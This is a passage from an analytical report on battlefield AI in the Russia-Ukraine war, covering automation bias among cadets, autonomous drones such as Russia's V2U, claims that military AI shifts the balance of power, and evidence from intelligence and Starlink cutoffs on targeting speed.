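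Cadets also changed their answer more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when it was still in training (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them. Neither factor had much effect on the public's answers.

The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to use. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and they conclude that training reduced only the tendency to trust too much. They say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there would be about 524 cadet trials with AI advice of any kind. Their total is 516, so it seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the first answer. If so, cadets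 who were right from the start and kept their answer were counted as rejecting the advice, and the 44% greatly overstates mistrust.

The result on automation bias looks stronger, though it does not establish that West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets were all at an American academy and took the survey three years after the public did, when chatbots had become common. They were also better at the task, getting 77% right in practice against 52% for the public, which is barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to accept advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but the two groups may differ in ways it does not capture. Samotin works at West Point, which has an interest in findings that its students do well.

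Deference would probably be worse in a command post than in the experiment. Each cadet made ten decisions in about twelve minutes, without fatigue or danger. About half of the advice was wrong, whereas an officer may see dozens of correct recommendations in a row. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer whose software has been right 95 times out of 100 may therefore be more likely to miss a mistake than a cadet whose advice was wrong about half the time.

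Other differences favour the officer. He has two minutes instead of seven seconds, can ask for another picture or call the person who reported the target, and has trained on the actual system. The experiment also left out errors of omission, in which people overlook a target because the software raised no alert. These may be common when recognition software misses a well-hidden gun. The study is good evidence that deference varies between groups and is not inevitable, but its 8% figure is a poor guide to the error rate of a brigade staff working at night.

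Standing orders may matter more than individual psychology. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that an officer isn't showing personal bias if he follows commanders' orders to trust the software more than its accuracy deserves. They see Lavender, a program Israel used in Gaza to search for suspected fighters, as an example. They think its use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. They also think early reports that its operators had only seconds per decision were probably wrong.

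### A target from headquarters, a drone that guides itself

Decision support and onboard guidance can also work together. For example, headquarters software might recommend striking a howitzer in a tree line, and an officer might approve the strike. The drone takes fifteen minutes to get there, loses its link on the way, and uses its own recognition model to find the gun. Both parts look semi-autonomous, because the officer chose the target and the drone attacked it. But if the howitzer has left and a second one stands 300 metres away, the drone may attack a gun that no one on its own side has seen.

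The directive counts weapons that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if crews use them in a way that maximises the chance that only the selected target is in view when the seeker switches on. That chance depends heavily on the size of the search area. If other vehicles are scattered at random, with an average of two per square kilometre, a circle with a radius of 100 metres contains at least one of them about 6% of the time. A radius of 500 metres covers 25 times the area, and the chance rises to about 79%. The same drone with the same software could reasonably count as semi-autonomous in the first case and autonomous in the second.

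Bondar and Mande's argument is strongest in this case, because inspecting the two parts separately can miss the problem. If the officer approved the target without looking, nobody made a real choice at headquarters or at the tree line. A review would have to follow one target from the first report to the explosion and record who saw what, and when. A short flight and a fresh drone picture just before the lock would do more to keep a person in control than an extra signature at headquarters.

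### The V2U

Russia's V2U attack drone is the strongest candidate for a weapon in this war that selects its own targets. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. Ukrainian technicians who examined captured V2Us found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software, but no communication parts through which an operator could control the drones. In combat, the drones flew in heavy jamming, appeared to choose their own targets, and used visual markings to coordinate in groups.

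Other accounts of the war in 2025 are more sceptical. Kateryna Stepanenko's study for ISW that year, which Kahn and colleagues cite, is titled *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Nover, reporting on Ukraine's use of AI, and Kostiuk and colleagues both found that people were still making the decisions. Both sources mainly concern Ukraine's forces, so they are weak evidence about a Russian drone. Bondar also has reason for caution, since she worked only from open sources and interviews, and Ukrainian officials have an interest in portraying Russian weapons as uncontrolled.

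Part of the disagreement is over definitions. In *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", but in the next sentence they call the V2U fully autonomous. They use "end-to-end" to mean that a drone can take a goal, plan its own route, find a target and decide how to strike it. The directive's standard is much lower. A drone that flies a route its crew programmed and then attacks the first lorry it recognises is an autonomous weapon system under the directive, even though it lacks end-to-end autonomy.

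The physical evidence does not quite settle even the easier test. A missing radio rules out a pilot, but a crew could still have selected the target by loading the coordinates or a picture of one particular depot before launch. The onboard computer shows that the drone could recognise vehicles, but not that it chose among them. The observed choice of targets is the most important evidence and the hardest to verify from the ground, because a witness who sees a drone hit a lorry cannot know what its crew told it to look for. The civilian casualties that Bondar reports do not settle the matter either, since remotely piloted drones also kill civilians. A captured drone's memory would help more. A stored image of one building would suggest a preselected target, while a list of vehicle types to attack would suggest that the drone makes the choice itself.

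## The argument that battlefield AI shifts the balance between states

Software that finds or attacks targets can change how an army fights without changing which state is stronger, but advocates of battlefield AI claim that it does both. David Ignatius made an early case for this in *A “Good” War Gave the Algorithm Its Opening*, a Washington Post column published in December 2022, soon after Ukraine's autumn advances. He had visited a camp for Ukrainian recruits in northern England, and Palantir staff had shown him a database they helped build for the US Army. He concluded that brave troops and Western technology had together produced "a revolution in warfare", which showed how lethally the United States and its allies could project power.

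Ignatius expected the West to keep its edge because its companies compete. Under Project Maven, firms competed every month to supply the Pentagon with the most accurate recognition models, whereas the Pentagon usually buys weapons that last thirty years. He thought this competition gave the West a big advantage over China and Russia, as long as the companies shared its democratic values. He also saw a danger in relying on them, since Elon Musk had briefly threatened that autumn to cut Ukraine's satellite link. Ignatius is a journalist and doesn't sell software, but he later warmly recommended *The Technological Republic*, which Palantir's chief executive, Karp, wrote with Zamiska.

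Alex Karp went much further, saying that the power of advanced algorithmic warfare systems "equates to having tactical nuclear weapons against an adversary with only conventional ones". Bruno Maçães quoted him in TIME in 2023. Tactical nuclear weapons are smaller nuclear weapons meant for the battlefield. If only one state had them, it could destroy any force its enemy assembled, and the enemy, unable to respond in kind, might give in to the threat alone. Russia has tactical nuclear weapons, so in this war the comparison can apply only to the conventional fighting.

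Maçães, who had seen Palantir's software at its London office, wrote that finding and striking a target now takes two or three minutes, where it might once have taken six hours. He wondered whether Russia could ever have moved heavy weapons to Bakhmut, a Donbas town where the armies fought for months, if Ukraine had had such a system from the start. The claim of two or three minutes is Maçães's own and describes the system in general, but *The Datafication of War*, Croft's briefing for the campaign group Drone Wars UK, presents it as Karp's statement about Ukraine.

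Karp has a commercial interest, because Palantir sells the systems he was describing. Croft reports that Britain's defence ministry gave the company a contract worth up to £240 million without competition. Maçães argued that Palantir would not have invested billions in technology it did not believe in. That may show sincerity, but the investment also gives the company a reason to convince buyers. Karp has scaled back his earlier claim that Palantir was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, saying in May 2026 that Ukrainians had built a large part of the system themselves (UNITED24 Media's *Palantir’s AI Vision Meets Its Strongest Test in Ukraine*). He has not retreated from the nuclear comparison. In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary of his book that included the sentence "The atomic age is ending", which the German broadcaster DW took to mean that deterrence would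 come to rest on AI.

### What counts as a revolution

The balance of power is relative, because one state's ability to defeat or coerce another depends on the strength of both. If Ukrainian and Russian gunners both become twice as effective, the war gets bloodier, but neither state gains an advantage over the other.

*The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026) defines a revolution in military affairs as a structural shift in which new technology leads to new ways of fighting, alters how states generate and use military power, and forces lasting changes in how they organise their armies. Established methods stop working, and armies that keep using them can no longer compete. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister in 2019 and 2020, wrote the article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. New technology alone does not meet his definition. Railways and the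 telegraph, for example, transformed supply and command in the nineteenth century but left the basic logic of fighting a battle largely intact.

If every army adapted to a revolution of this kind at the same speed, war would look very different but the balance of power between states would stay the same. A state gains only if it adapts sooner or better than its rivals.

The idea dates from the 1970s and 1980s, when Soviet theorists predicted that networks linking reconnaissance to precision weapons could give early adopters more than a tenfold advantage. American strategists adopted the idea and added that armies would need new doctrine and organisation to exploit it. The 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition quickly drove Iraq's large army out of Kuwait, seemed to prove them right. They predicted that advanced forces would decisively beat larger, less advanced ones by seeing more, striking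 more accurately and coordinating faster. Western governments planned accordingly and, by Zagorodnyuk's account, ended up with smaller forces, smaller stocks of ammunition and a few very expensive weapons. The current argument relies on the same three mechanisms, with software handling more of the detection and coordination.

### Where the advocates differ

In an interview with Gardels in *AI & Drones*, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, calls the change the largest revolution in military affairs in history. He thinks analysts should compare the whole systems that let an army see, decide, strike and update faster than its enemy, instead of comparing drones or launchers. He also explains why a lead might grow. In *Why Technology Will Define the Future of Geopolitics* (2023), he wrote that earlier technologies, from bronze to nuclear fission, had a clear threshold of mastery,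 and that a country that reached it had caught up. AI can help produce further inventions, so the leader may keep pulling away.

Schmidt's ventures develop drones for Ukraine, and he discloses in *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* (2025), an essay he wrote with a colleague, that he invests in companies that supply them. He does not think the United States, home to the leading AI companies, is ready for this kind of war, a case he made in 2024 with Mark Milley, formerly America's top general (NHPR's *Why the U.S. isn't ready for wars of the future* (2024)). So even on his account, having the best AI industry does not automatically make a state's army stronger.

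Zagorodnyuk puts less weight on AI. He thinks the most important change is that accurate weapons have become cheap enough to use in huge numbers. Delta matters in his account because it shows crews where to send them, and he points out that a drone can be simple when it only has to do the last part of the job. He considers fully autonomous weapons immature and says that most of the intelligence in drone warfare is still human. Unlike earlier theorists, he thinks the new methods favour the defender, at least for now. In his view, the army that adapts fastest gains the advantage, and he finds Ukraine ahead in some areas and Russia in others. He wants NATO to learn from Ukraine, which gives him a reason to stress how widely Ukraine's experience applies.

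In *Ukraine's Drone War*, a report for the Hudson Institute in Washington, Can Kasapoğlu argues that the advantage goes chiefly to the side that can observe, orient, decide and act faster, and in many places at once. He uses the term "hyperwar" for fighting in which AI, sensors and software bring this cycle to machine speed. He also regards Ukraine's labelled combat footage as a strategic asset, because other states have nothing comparable to train their models on. However, he warns that nearly all unmanned systems in the war depend on Chinese parts or materials, and that drones cannot yet fully replace artillery, armour or aircraft. He adds that Russia is adapting quickly. Its elite drone organisation, Rubicon, grew from about 1,450 people in 2025 to roughly 5,000 by the spring of 2026.

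Karp has made a similar point about Russia. On 1 December 2026 the Russian state news agency reported him as saying that the West chronically underestimates Russia and that Russia adapts well to changes in military technology (РИА Новости's *Глава Palantir заявил, что Россию недооценивают* (2026)). The agency has every reason to publicise such a remark, but the remark fits poorly with comparing battlefield AI to nuclear weapons that only one side has.

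Some Russian strategists accept that war has changed but think AI plays a minor part. Ruslan Pukhov, who directs the Moscow think tank CAST, and Yuri Baluyevsky, chief of Russia's General Staff from 2004 to 2008, describe a "tectonic shift" in *The Digital War Is the New Reality*. They attribute it to small, cheap hardware and better networks, and they expect AI to remain secondary for a long time.

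### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument step by step. Its strongest version combines Ignatius's faith in Western companies, Kasapoğlu's emphasis on speed and data, and Schmidt's case for a growing lead:

1. AI makes targeting faster and better.
2. Faster and better targeting produces results on the battlefield.
3. Those results can decide a war, or make up for smaller numbers.
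4. Rivals cannot soon copy the lead or find a way to counter it.
5. Rivals perceive the lead and act differently because of it.

If all five premises are true, the state with the better systems can defeat or coerce others more easily than before. The first four would be enough to show that it could win a war. Coercion without war also requires the fifth, because a threat works only if its target believes it. Each premise could fail even if the earlier ones hold, so the argument as a whole is easy to overrate. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, all five together have about a 33% chance.

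**Faster and better targeting.** If AI makes targeting faster and better, units in Ukraine should strike targets sooner after detecting them once they receive AI tools, and a larger share of their strikes should hit real targets. The comparison has to separate AI from ordinary software, because a shared map can save more time than a recognition model. It also has to count errors, because a unit that strikes twice as fast but hits twice as many decoys has not improved its targeting.

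If the argument is right, units with the software should destroy more Russian guns and vehicles for every hundred shells or drones they use. The rate matters because a brigade that receives more drones will destroy more targets even with paper maps. The gains should also shrink when the software fails, for example during a satellite outage. Russian gunners and staff officers should move more often, spread out and keep their headquarters further back if they know that the enemy will find them within minutes.

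**Deciding a war or making up for numbers.** A simple model shows how much more effective a smaller army must be to keep the ratio of forces constant. Kasapoğlu discusses the equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester developed in 1916, in which each side's losses depend on the size and effectiveness of the other. Suppose Ukraine has U soldiers, who each put u Russians out of action per day, and Russia has R soldiers, who each put r Ukrainians out of action per day. Russia then loses uU soldiers a day and Ukraine loses rR. The armies shrink at the same proportional rate when uU/R = rR/U, or uU² = rR². If Russia has twice as many soldiers, u must be four times r, which means Ukraine inflicts two casualties for each one it suffers.

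Kasapoğlu thinks such models are too simple, because a drone's effectiveness changes with its operator's skill, the terrain and the jamming. The basic version also leaves out recruits. Still, the model helps to show what to look for. If better targeting makes up for Ukraine's smaller numbers, the ratio of Russian to Ukrainian losses should be at least the ratio of their forces, after allowing for how quickly each side can replace its soldiers. If better targeting can decide the war, Ukraine should also retake large areas, or Russia should run short of troops and settle.

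A thinly held front would be weaker evidence of AI's effect. Kasapoğlu's figures imply that Ukraine holds its immediate forward line with about 40 to 60 soldiers per kilometre, while Germany had roughly 2,200 per kilometre on the Western Front in 1915. The figures are not directly comparable because the German one counts whole divisions. Armies had also been spreading out since the Napoleonic Wars, when about 12,000 soldiers per kilometre was normal, so AI cannot explain most of the decline.

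Ukraine's advantage in speed and accuracy should persist, and Russian jamming, decoys and dispersal should reduce it only briefly. If Schmidt is right that leads compound, the gap should widen. The lead depends on how long Russia takes to copy an improvement compared with how often Ukraine introduces new ones. If copying takes three months and Ukraine introduces an improvement every two months, it is always at least one ahead. If it introduces one every six months, it leads only half the time, and an offensive that starts when it has no lead gets no benefit.

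If battlefield AI shifts the balance against Russia, its leaders should reduce their demands, give up some operations or accept worse terms because they expect to lose to better targeting. Other governments should become more cautious about attacking states that have such systems. Maçães heard a more ambitious version of the argument in London, in which two opponents run simulations, reach the same forecast and never fight, though he thought it probably utopian. Schmidt expects a different response. If one side lets its drones attack without human approval, its enemy may feel forced to do the same, as he says happened with poison gas in the First World War. Heavy Russian spending on similar software would therefore be ambiguous evidence, because it would show that Moscow takes its opponent's lead seriously but would also make that lead less likely to last.

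## What faster targeting has changed in combat

Ukrainian soldiers say they now fire on targets within minutes of a report, which is probably true of well-equipped units. The argument that AI shifts the balance of power also assumes that AI helps cause this speed and that the speed changes what happens in battle. Nobody has tested these assumptions by giving the software to some brigades and withholding it from others. The best substitutes for such a test are a NATO exercise in Estonia and three occasions when one side suddenly lost intelligence or satellite links.

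### From twenty minutes to four

A battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps told Méheut and Konovalova that artillery now fires its first rounds three to five minutes after a unit reports an enemy position, down from at least 20. A Ukrainian artilleryman quoted in *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) also gives three to five minutes, provided his crew has live video from a reconnaissance drone. Without it, crews work from relayed coordinates, which takes longer and makes their fire less accurate.

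Kostiuk and colleagues put the time between finding and striking a target at under five minutes for drones, artillery and long-range weapons. Myronenko, the former deputy defence minister, reports the largest improvement, saying in *Ukraine's digital war tool cut the time between finding and striking* that Delta reduced that time from days to around two minutes.

| Who gives the time | Weapon | Clock starts | Clock stops | Before | Now |
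|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khartiia Corps officer, in Méheut and Konovalova, August 2026 | Artillery | A unit reports a position | First rounds fired | At least 20 minutes | 3–5 minutes |
| Artilleryman, in Kuragina, November 2026 | Artillery | Probably when the crew starts watching | Crew opens fire | Not given | 3–5 minutes |
| Kostiuk and colleagues, February 2026 | Drones, artillery, long-range weapons | Not defined | Not defined | Not given | Under 5 minutes |
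| Myronenko, undated | Not specified | Not defined | Not defined | Days | About 2 minutes |

The present-day figures are similar, but the starting points differ widely. Going from 20 minutes to four is a fivefold gain, while going from one day to two minutes is a 720-fold gain. Myronenko and the Khartiia officer are probably describing different tasks. A battalion could always shell a howitzer in front of it within the hour, whereas a strike on a depot seen in a satellite picture might take days.

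None of these times exactly measures the time from detection to strike. The Khartiia officer counts from the report, which leaves out the minutes an analyst takes to identify the gun. The officer also stops counting when the battery fires, although a shell needs up to a minute to land. The difference is larger for drones. An attack drone launched ten kilometres away and flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs six minutes to arrive, so a two-minute cycle is possible only if the drone is already in the air nearby or if the timing stops at the order to attack.

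All four figures are also typical or best times, given from memory or in general terms by people who are proud of their units or their software. A median from strike records would be more reliable, since a battery that usually fires in four minutes may take forty when its connection is down. But the artillery figures come from serving soldiers describing a routine task, and they match. A fall from about 20 minutes to about four is a reasonable estimate for good units with a working connection.

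### Whether the target is still there

A faster strike helps only if the target would otherwise have escaped. Andreasen explains in the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works* that every hand-off between headquarters takes time, during which a vehicle can reach cover or drive out of range.

If a howitzer stays in one place for 15 minutes on average and is equally likely to leave in any minute, the chance that it is still there after *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/15), where e is about 2.718. That chance is 77% after four minutes and 26% after 20. A battery that can strike in four minutes instead of 20 would therefore find the howitzer in place about three times as often, using the same gun and shells.

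The enemy can respond by moving more often. If the howitzer stays only five minutes on average, the chance that it is still there after four minutes falls to 45%.

| Average stay | Still there after 20 minutes | After 4 minutes | After 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 72% | 94% | 97% |
| 15 minutes | 26% | 77% | 88% |
| 5 minutes | 2% | 45% | 67% |

The result depends only on the ratio of the response time to the time the target stays. If a crew cuts its stay to a third, the other side must also cut its response to a third, from four minutes to 80 seconds, to get back to 77%. Aiming and shell flight alone may use up most of that. Even the slow battery does well against a target that stays an hour, so speed adds little against dug-in guns, depots and bridges.

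The assumption that the gun may leave at any moment is a simplification, because crews often follow a drill. If a crew always leaves after exactly 15 minutes and a drone spots it at a random point in its stay, a four-minute strike has a 73% chance of arriving in time, nearly the same as under the earlier assumption, but a 20-minute strike always arrives too late.

Moving also reduces the howitzer crew's firing time. Suppose the crew needs three minutes at each position to set up and pack, and ten minutes to drive to the next one. With 15-minute stays, it fires for 12 minutes out of every 25, or 48% of the time. With five-minute stays, it fires for two minutes out of every 15, or 13%. The gun survives more often but fires for about a quarter as much of the time, a gain for the opposing side that would not appear in counts of destroyed equipment.

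There is evidence for this kind of effect at longer range. HIMARS rocket strikes forced Russia to move its supply hubs much further from the front and slowed its resupply, according to the Daily Herald. Fast targeting can make an army hide its depots and keep its guns moving even if later strikes miss.

### Two battalions in a day

In 2025 more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries trained in Estonia in an exercise called Hedgehog. Ten Ukrainian drone specialists joined the Estonian units and brought Delta. Kirichenko's article for CEPA, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the drone teams knocked out two battalions of the opposing British and Estonian force in a single day, leaving the larger formations they belonged to unable to fight. A former Estonian drone specialist who took part called the outcome for the opposing force "horrible".

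A Ukrainian officer with the call sign Crow told Méheut and Konovalova that alliance vehicles appeared continuously on Delta's screen, each a click away from destruction. Crow said the AI that Ukraine is adding to Delta helped spot them so quickly. This is one of the few first-hand statements that trained models, and not just the shared map, sped up a fight.

The destruction was simulated, and neither article explains how the umpires decided that a drone had killed a vehicle, how much jamming the drones faced, or what weapons the alliance units had to shoot them down. These details could change the result a great deal. If the umpires counted every drone that reached a vehicle as a kill, but in combat only one in four would have got through jamming and nets and done serious damage, the drones would have destroyed a quarter as many vehicles as the exercise recorded.

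The alliance units may also have been easy targets. Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka, the group that created Delta, says the speed of decision-making surprised allied forces. Units that have not learned to fear drones probably park for longer, and the table above shows that even a slow targeting cycle can hit vehicles that stay for an hour. Russian crews have had years to learn this. Hedgehog is therefore good evidence that a small, experienced team with cheap drones and a shared map can badly hurt unprepared NATO battalions. It shows much less about what Delta adds against Russia, and its results don't separate the effect of the software from the team's skill.

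### Six days without American intelligence

In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing some of the intelligence that officers in Wiesbaden had been passing to Ukraine since 2022. President Trump ordered a freeze on assistance on 3 March, after a televised quarrel with President Zelensky, and lifted it on 11 March, according to Entous's *The Separation* (2025). The Kyiv Independent's *'We will adapt'* (2025) reports that intelligence sharing stopped on 5 March, so this part of the freeze lasted about six days.

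Accounts differ on what the pause stopped. Defense One's *Even a brief pause in the flow of US arms and intel* (2025) cites a source who said it covered only intelligence collected over Russian territory. A reporter for The Economist wrote that Washington had also cut a link for alerts and, before that, targeting data for HIMARS. A Ukrainian officer quoted in the Daily Herald said that coordinates had stopped arriving in recent weeks. If the supply fell gradually before the official date of 5 March, comparing the days before and after that date understates the effect of the cutoff.

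The fighting changed most in Russia's Kursk region, where Ukraine had seized land in a surprise attack in August 2024. Russia retook about 285 square kilometres between the quarrel on 28 February and the talks that ended the freeze on US support, according to the Washington Examiner's *Did the US intel and military support pause lead to Russia's Kursk advance?* (2025). Ukraine had held about 1,330 square kilometres at its peak, and by 12 March Russia had recovered slightly more than 70% of that. By those figures, Russian forces advanced about seven times as fast in these 11 days as over the previous six months.

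ISW's George Barros told the Washington Examiner that losing real-time information makes it harder to hit moving troops and supplies, and lets an enemy gather for an attack unseen. He was "pretty confident" that the pause in intelligence sharing hastened Ukraine's decision to withdraw, but he also thought Russia might have pushed the Ukrainians out anyway. According to *ISW: Suspension of intelligence sharing* (Diakonov, 2025), ISW's published assessment was that the pause may have been one factor.

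The other factors were strong. Russia had carefully prepared the phase that began on 8 March, according to Meduza's *A costly gamble* (2025). In the days before, its troops had retaken two villages, cut one supply line and come close to the main road from the Ukrainian city of Sumy to Sudzha, the chief town under Ukrainian control. In *Ukraine Retreats From All but a Sliver of Land* (2025), the military analyst Franz-Stefan Gady described months of preparation. Russian and North Korean troops had been attacking the flanks since December, and by mid-February their drones could reach the supply roads.

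The Insider's *The Kursk gambit* concludes that the pause did not trigger the withdrawal, which was overdue by early March. It mentions Russia's heavy use of glide bombs and of cable-guided drones, which jammers cannot stop. But it cites Ukrainian servicemen who said the pause affected precision strikes with Western rocket launchers.

Weapons deliveries stopped in the same week, which makes the effect of intelligence harder to isolate. Ukraine was also short of useful long-range weapons before the freeze. Entous reports that the American commander in Europe had refused to release Ukraine's last 18 long-range ATACMS missiles for Kursk, because that older model was unlikely to get through Russian air defences there.

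Soldiers along the rest of the front noticed little. Those who spoke to the Kyiv Independent, including men near Kharkiv and Pokrovsk, said they rely on their own drones and on Delta, and an artilleryman fighting in Kursk said the same. They spoke only days into the pause and had reason to sound defiant, but their view makes sense because a brigade's own drones cover the ground just ahead of it. American satellites and aircraft matter more for targets further back and for air defence. Ukraine keeps its long-range radars off to hide them and turns them on when satellites warn of a launch, so experts expected the pause to do the most damage in the cities.

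The fighting in Kursk is a poor test of Ukraine's own software because Starlink did not work inside Russia, as soldiers told the Kyiv Independent. Units there lacked the connection that supports the four-minute cycle elsewhere, so they had less to fall back on when the United States stopped providing coordinates. The episode shows only that the intelligence cutoff quickly weakened long-range rocket strikes and may have sped up a retreat that other causes had made likely.

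### Russia loses Starlink

Russian troops had never had legal access to Starlink, but they had smuggled in terminals and come to depend on them. The terminals carried live drone video to command posts, where officers used it to correct artillery fire and guide assault groups. From late 2025, Russia's Rubicon organisation also fitted terminals to attack drones so that operators could steer them at moving vehicles far behind the front.

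Ukraine and SpaceX acted after a drone reportedly guided through Starlink hit a passenger train on 27 January 2026. By 31 January, terminals moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour lost their signal. On 2 February Fedorov, then defence minister, announced a list of approved terminals, and SpaceX began disconnecting the rest. The Insider's *No connection* (2026) gives these dates and reports that Russian war bloggers complained that command posts had no video. One propagandist wrote that control in some sectors had fallen back to the level of 2022. *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline* (Naber, 2026) reports that Ukrainian troops intercepted a radio message in which a Russian soldier said his side was left with "radios, cables and pigeons". Rubicon stopped posting videos of strikes deep in the Ukrainian rear.

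On 8 and 9 February Ukrainian forces attacked in the east of the Zaporizhzhia region. United24 Media's *Ukraine makes fastest battlefield gain* reports that ISW judged the counterattacks "likely exploit" the Starlink block. By calculations based on ISW's data, Ukraine retook more than 200 square kilometres in under a week, but a more cautious estimate is 49 square kilometres. The difference comes partly from land that neither side firmly held. *Russians cut off from the Starlink system* (2026), from the Warsaw think tank OSW, notes that Ukrainian mapmakers disputed whether Russia had ever captured two of the places involved.

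A Ukrainian drone operator with the call sign Giovanni estimated in The Star's *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026) that the Russians had lost half their capacity for offence. Clash counts from Ukraine's General Staff do not confirm this, though they also do not rule out a local collapse in the sector where Ukraine attacked. The General Staff counted 338 clashes on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February, a fall of at least 40%. However, 1 February was unusually violent. The average for January and February was around 180 clashes a day, so the fighting afterwards may have been close to normal.

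Ukraine had also moved large forces to the south, which alone could explain much of the advance. On 10 February Russia's internet regulator began slowing Telegram, the messaging app that many Russian units used to send coordinates and drone video, according to *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026). This may have slowed the Russian response, but it cannot explain the attack, which began two days earlier. The authorities later agreed to delay the slowdown in the war zone.

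Russia's loss of video and the arrival of fresh Ukrainian troops probably both contributed to Ukraine's gains. Russian confusion would have gained Ukraine little ground without those troops, who would have faced faster artillery if Russian video had still worked. Russia had much the same drones, shells and soldiers on 1 February as a week later, so this episode is better evidence for the value of satellite links than anything in Kursk.

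Kolomychenko expected Russian command to become less efficient but not to collapse, since troops still had radios and fibre-optic cable. Ukrainians estimated that Russia would need up to six months to rebuild its system. In June ISW still thought that Russian forces were failing to adapt their drone tactics, partly because of persistent Ukrainian strikes, according to 24 Канал's *Потеря Starlink для россиян играет на руку Украине* (2026). Losing Starlink slowed Russia's army and deprived it of a class of deep-strike drone, but Russia kept attacking throughout.

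### A speed limit on Ukraine's drones

Ukraine suffered a similar loss in the autumn. On 14 October 2026, drones that used Starshield, SpaceX's military service, began losing their connection above 160 kilometres an hour. The threshold fell to between 60 and 80 the next day and rose again a day later, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). The limits ended on 24 October, but Zelensky announced on 12 November that they were back. SpaceX denied imposing any limits and blamed a technical fault, according to Cook (2026) in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*. Military sources told Myronyshena (2026) that by 27 November the limits applied only over Russian-occupied territory, as reported in *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*.

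Ukrainian pilots use Starshield to steer drones at trucks, depots and command posts up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Slower drones are easier for Russian gun crews to shoot down. On the first day, Oko Gora, a project that collects public footage, recorded 71% fewer hits on Russian equipment than the previous month's average. One Ukrainian commander told reporters that his unit had lost more than $1 million worth of drones in the first night.

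Of the three interruptions, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of a single change. Ukraine had the same maps, models, drones, warheads and crews on 14 October as on the day before, and ordinary Starlink, which carries most of its military communications, kept running. Almost the only thing that changed was the link to drones in flight, and recorded hits fell by more than two thirds.

One day is a small sample, though, and daily totals vary. Crews may also have grounded their drones while they worked out what had happened, which would reduce hits without showing how the drones perform at lower speed. Over a longer period, the effect on air defence was smaller. NV's *ISW finds Ukraine's jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026) reported that Ukraine's interception rate for Russian jet-powered drones, which interceptors must be fast to catch, fell only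 from 77% to about 74%.

The strikes that Starshield makes possible had also been affecting the ground war. Axe (2026) writes in *Starlink helped Ukraine pull off Operation Vivaldi* that satellite-linked drones helped Ukraine retake 277 square kilometres north of the town of Lyman. He warns that the speed limit might help Russia take the land back. The estimates for November show no large Russian advance, although the limits were in force for only part of that time.

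### Software, links, drones and shells

Commentators tend to credit these changes to whichever element they study. ICDS's *Russia's War in Ukraine*, from an Estonian think tank, accepts that the number of drones matters but calls their integration into the targeting cycle decisive. Kostiuk and colleagues credit satellite links with bringing the cycle under five minutes, and in another chapter credit Kropyva and Delta with shortening the same times. Both can be true, because gunners need a connection to receive a shared map, and a fast connection saves little time if it carries only voice messages. The two savings overlap, so they cannot be added together.

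A hypothetical example shows why no fixed share of the gain can be credited to any one element. Suppose a brigade finds 100 targets a day that stay in place for 15 minutes on average, has ammunition for 40 strikes, and checks that each target is still there before firing. If each strike comes 20 minutes after the target is found, 26 targets are still there, and the brigade can strike all of them. Ammunition for 100 strikes would not increase that number. Cutting the delay to four minutes leaves 77 targets in place, but the brigade can strike only 40 of them, a gain of 14. With both changes, it can strike all 77, a gain of 51.

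In two cases during the war, losing information made existing weapons less useful. In March 2025 Ukraine still had rocket launchers but lacked some of the coordinates they needed. In February 2026 Russia had plenty of drones but could no longer steer some of them or watch their video. Information could not replace weapons either, since the coordinates that remained in Kursk did not make up for a lack of missiles able to get through air defences.

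Accuracy is harder to assess than speed. Lyuba Shipovich of Dignitas told CEPA that tools like Delta have "dramatically reduced friendly fire", but she gave no figures. The claim is plausible because Delta's map shows everyone's positions. There is no public comparison of how many targets Ukrainian units destroy per hundred shells or drones with and without the software.

The contribution of AI in the narrow sense is the least certain. All three interruptions removed satellite links or American intelligence, and none removed only a recognition model. The Khartiia officer's saving of about 16 minutes comes after a unit has reported the target, so faster messages and a shared map can explain most of it. Recognition software is used earlier, to help someone notice the gun, and the main evidence that it helps with this in combat is Crow's account of an exercise.

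Ukraine's ministers have preferred to announce totals, but the ministry could use the records in Delta's Target Hub to compare similar brigades before and after they received Avengers. It could then publish the median time and the number of hits per hundred drones.

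## Why better targeting has helped hold ground more than take it

A brigade can destroy more vehicles with the same number of drones and still gain no land. The argument's third premise is that better targeting can decide a war or make up for smaller numbers. Whether it can depends largely on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether taking territory or holding it is easier for equal effort. If good surveillance helps defenders more than attackers, it may make a state very hard to conquer but leave that state unable to retake lost territory.

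### Gathering and moving in plain view

Attackers traditionally concentrate tanks, infantry, engineers and artillery at one point to surprise the enemy and break through before they can react. Kasapoğlu considers this method incompatible with a battlefield that drones and satellites watch constantly.

The more vehicles gather in one place, the more likely drones are to notice them. If drones have a 2% chance of noticing any one parked vehicle in a given hour, they have about a 64% chance of noticing at least one of fifty, and finding one usually reveals the rest. At the same rate, a single gun in a defender's tree line has a 98% chance of staying hidden for that hour.

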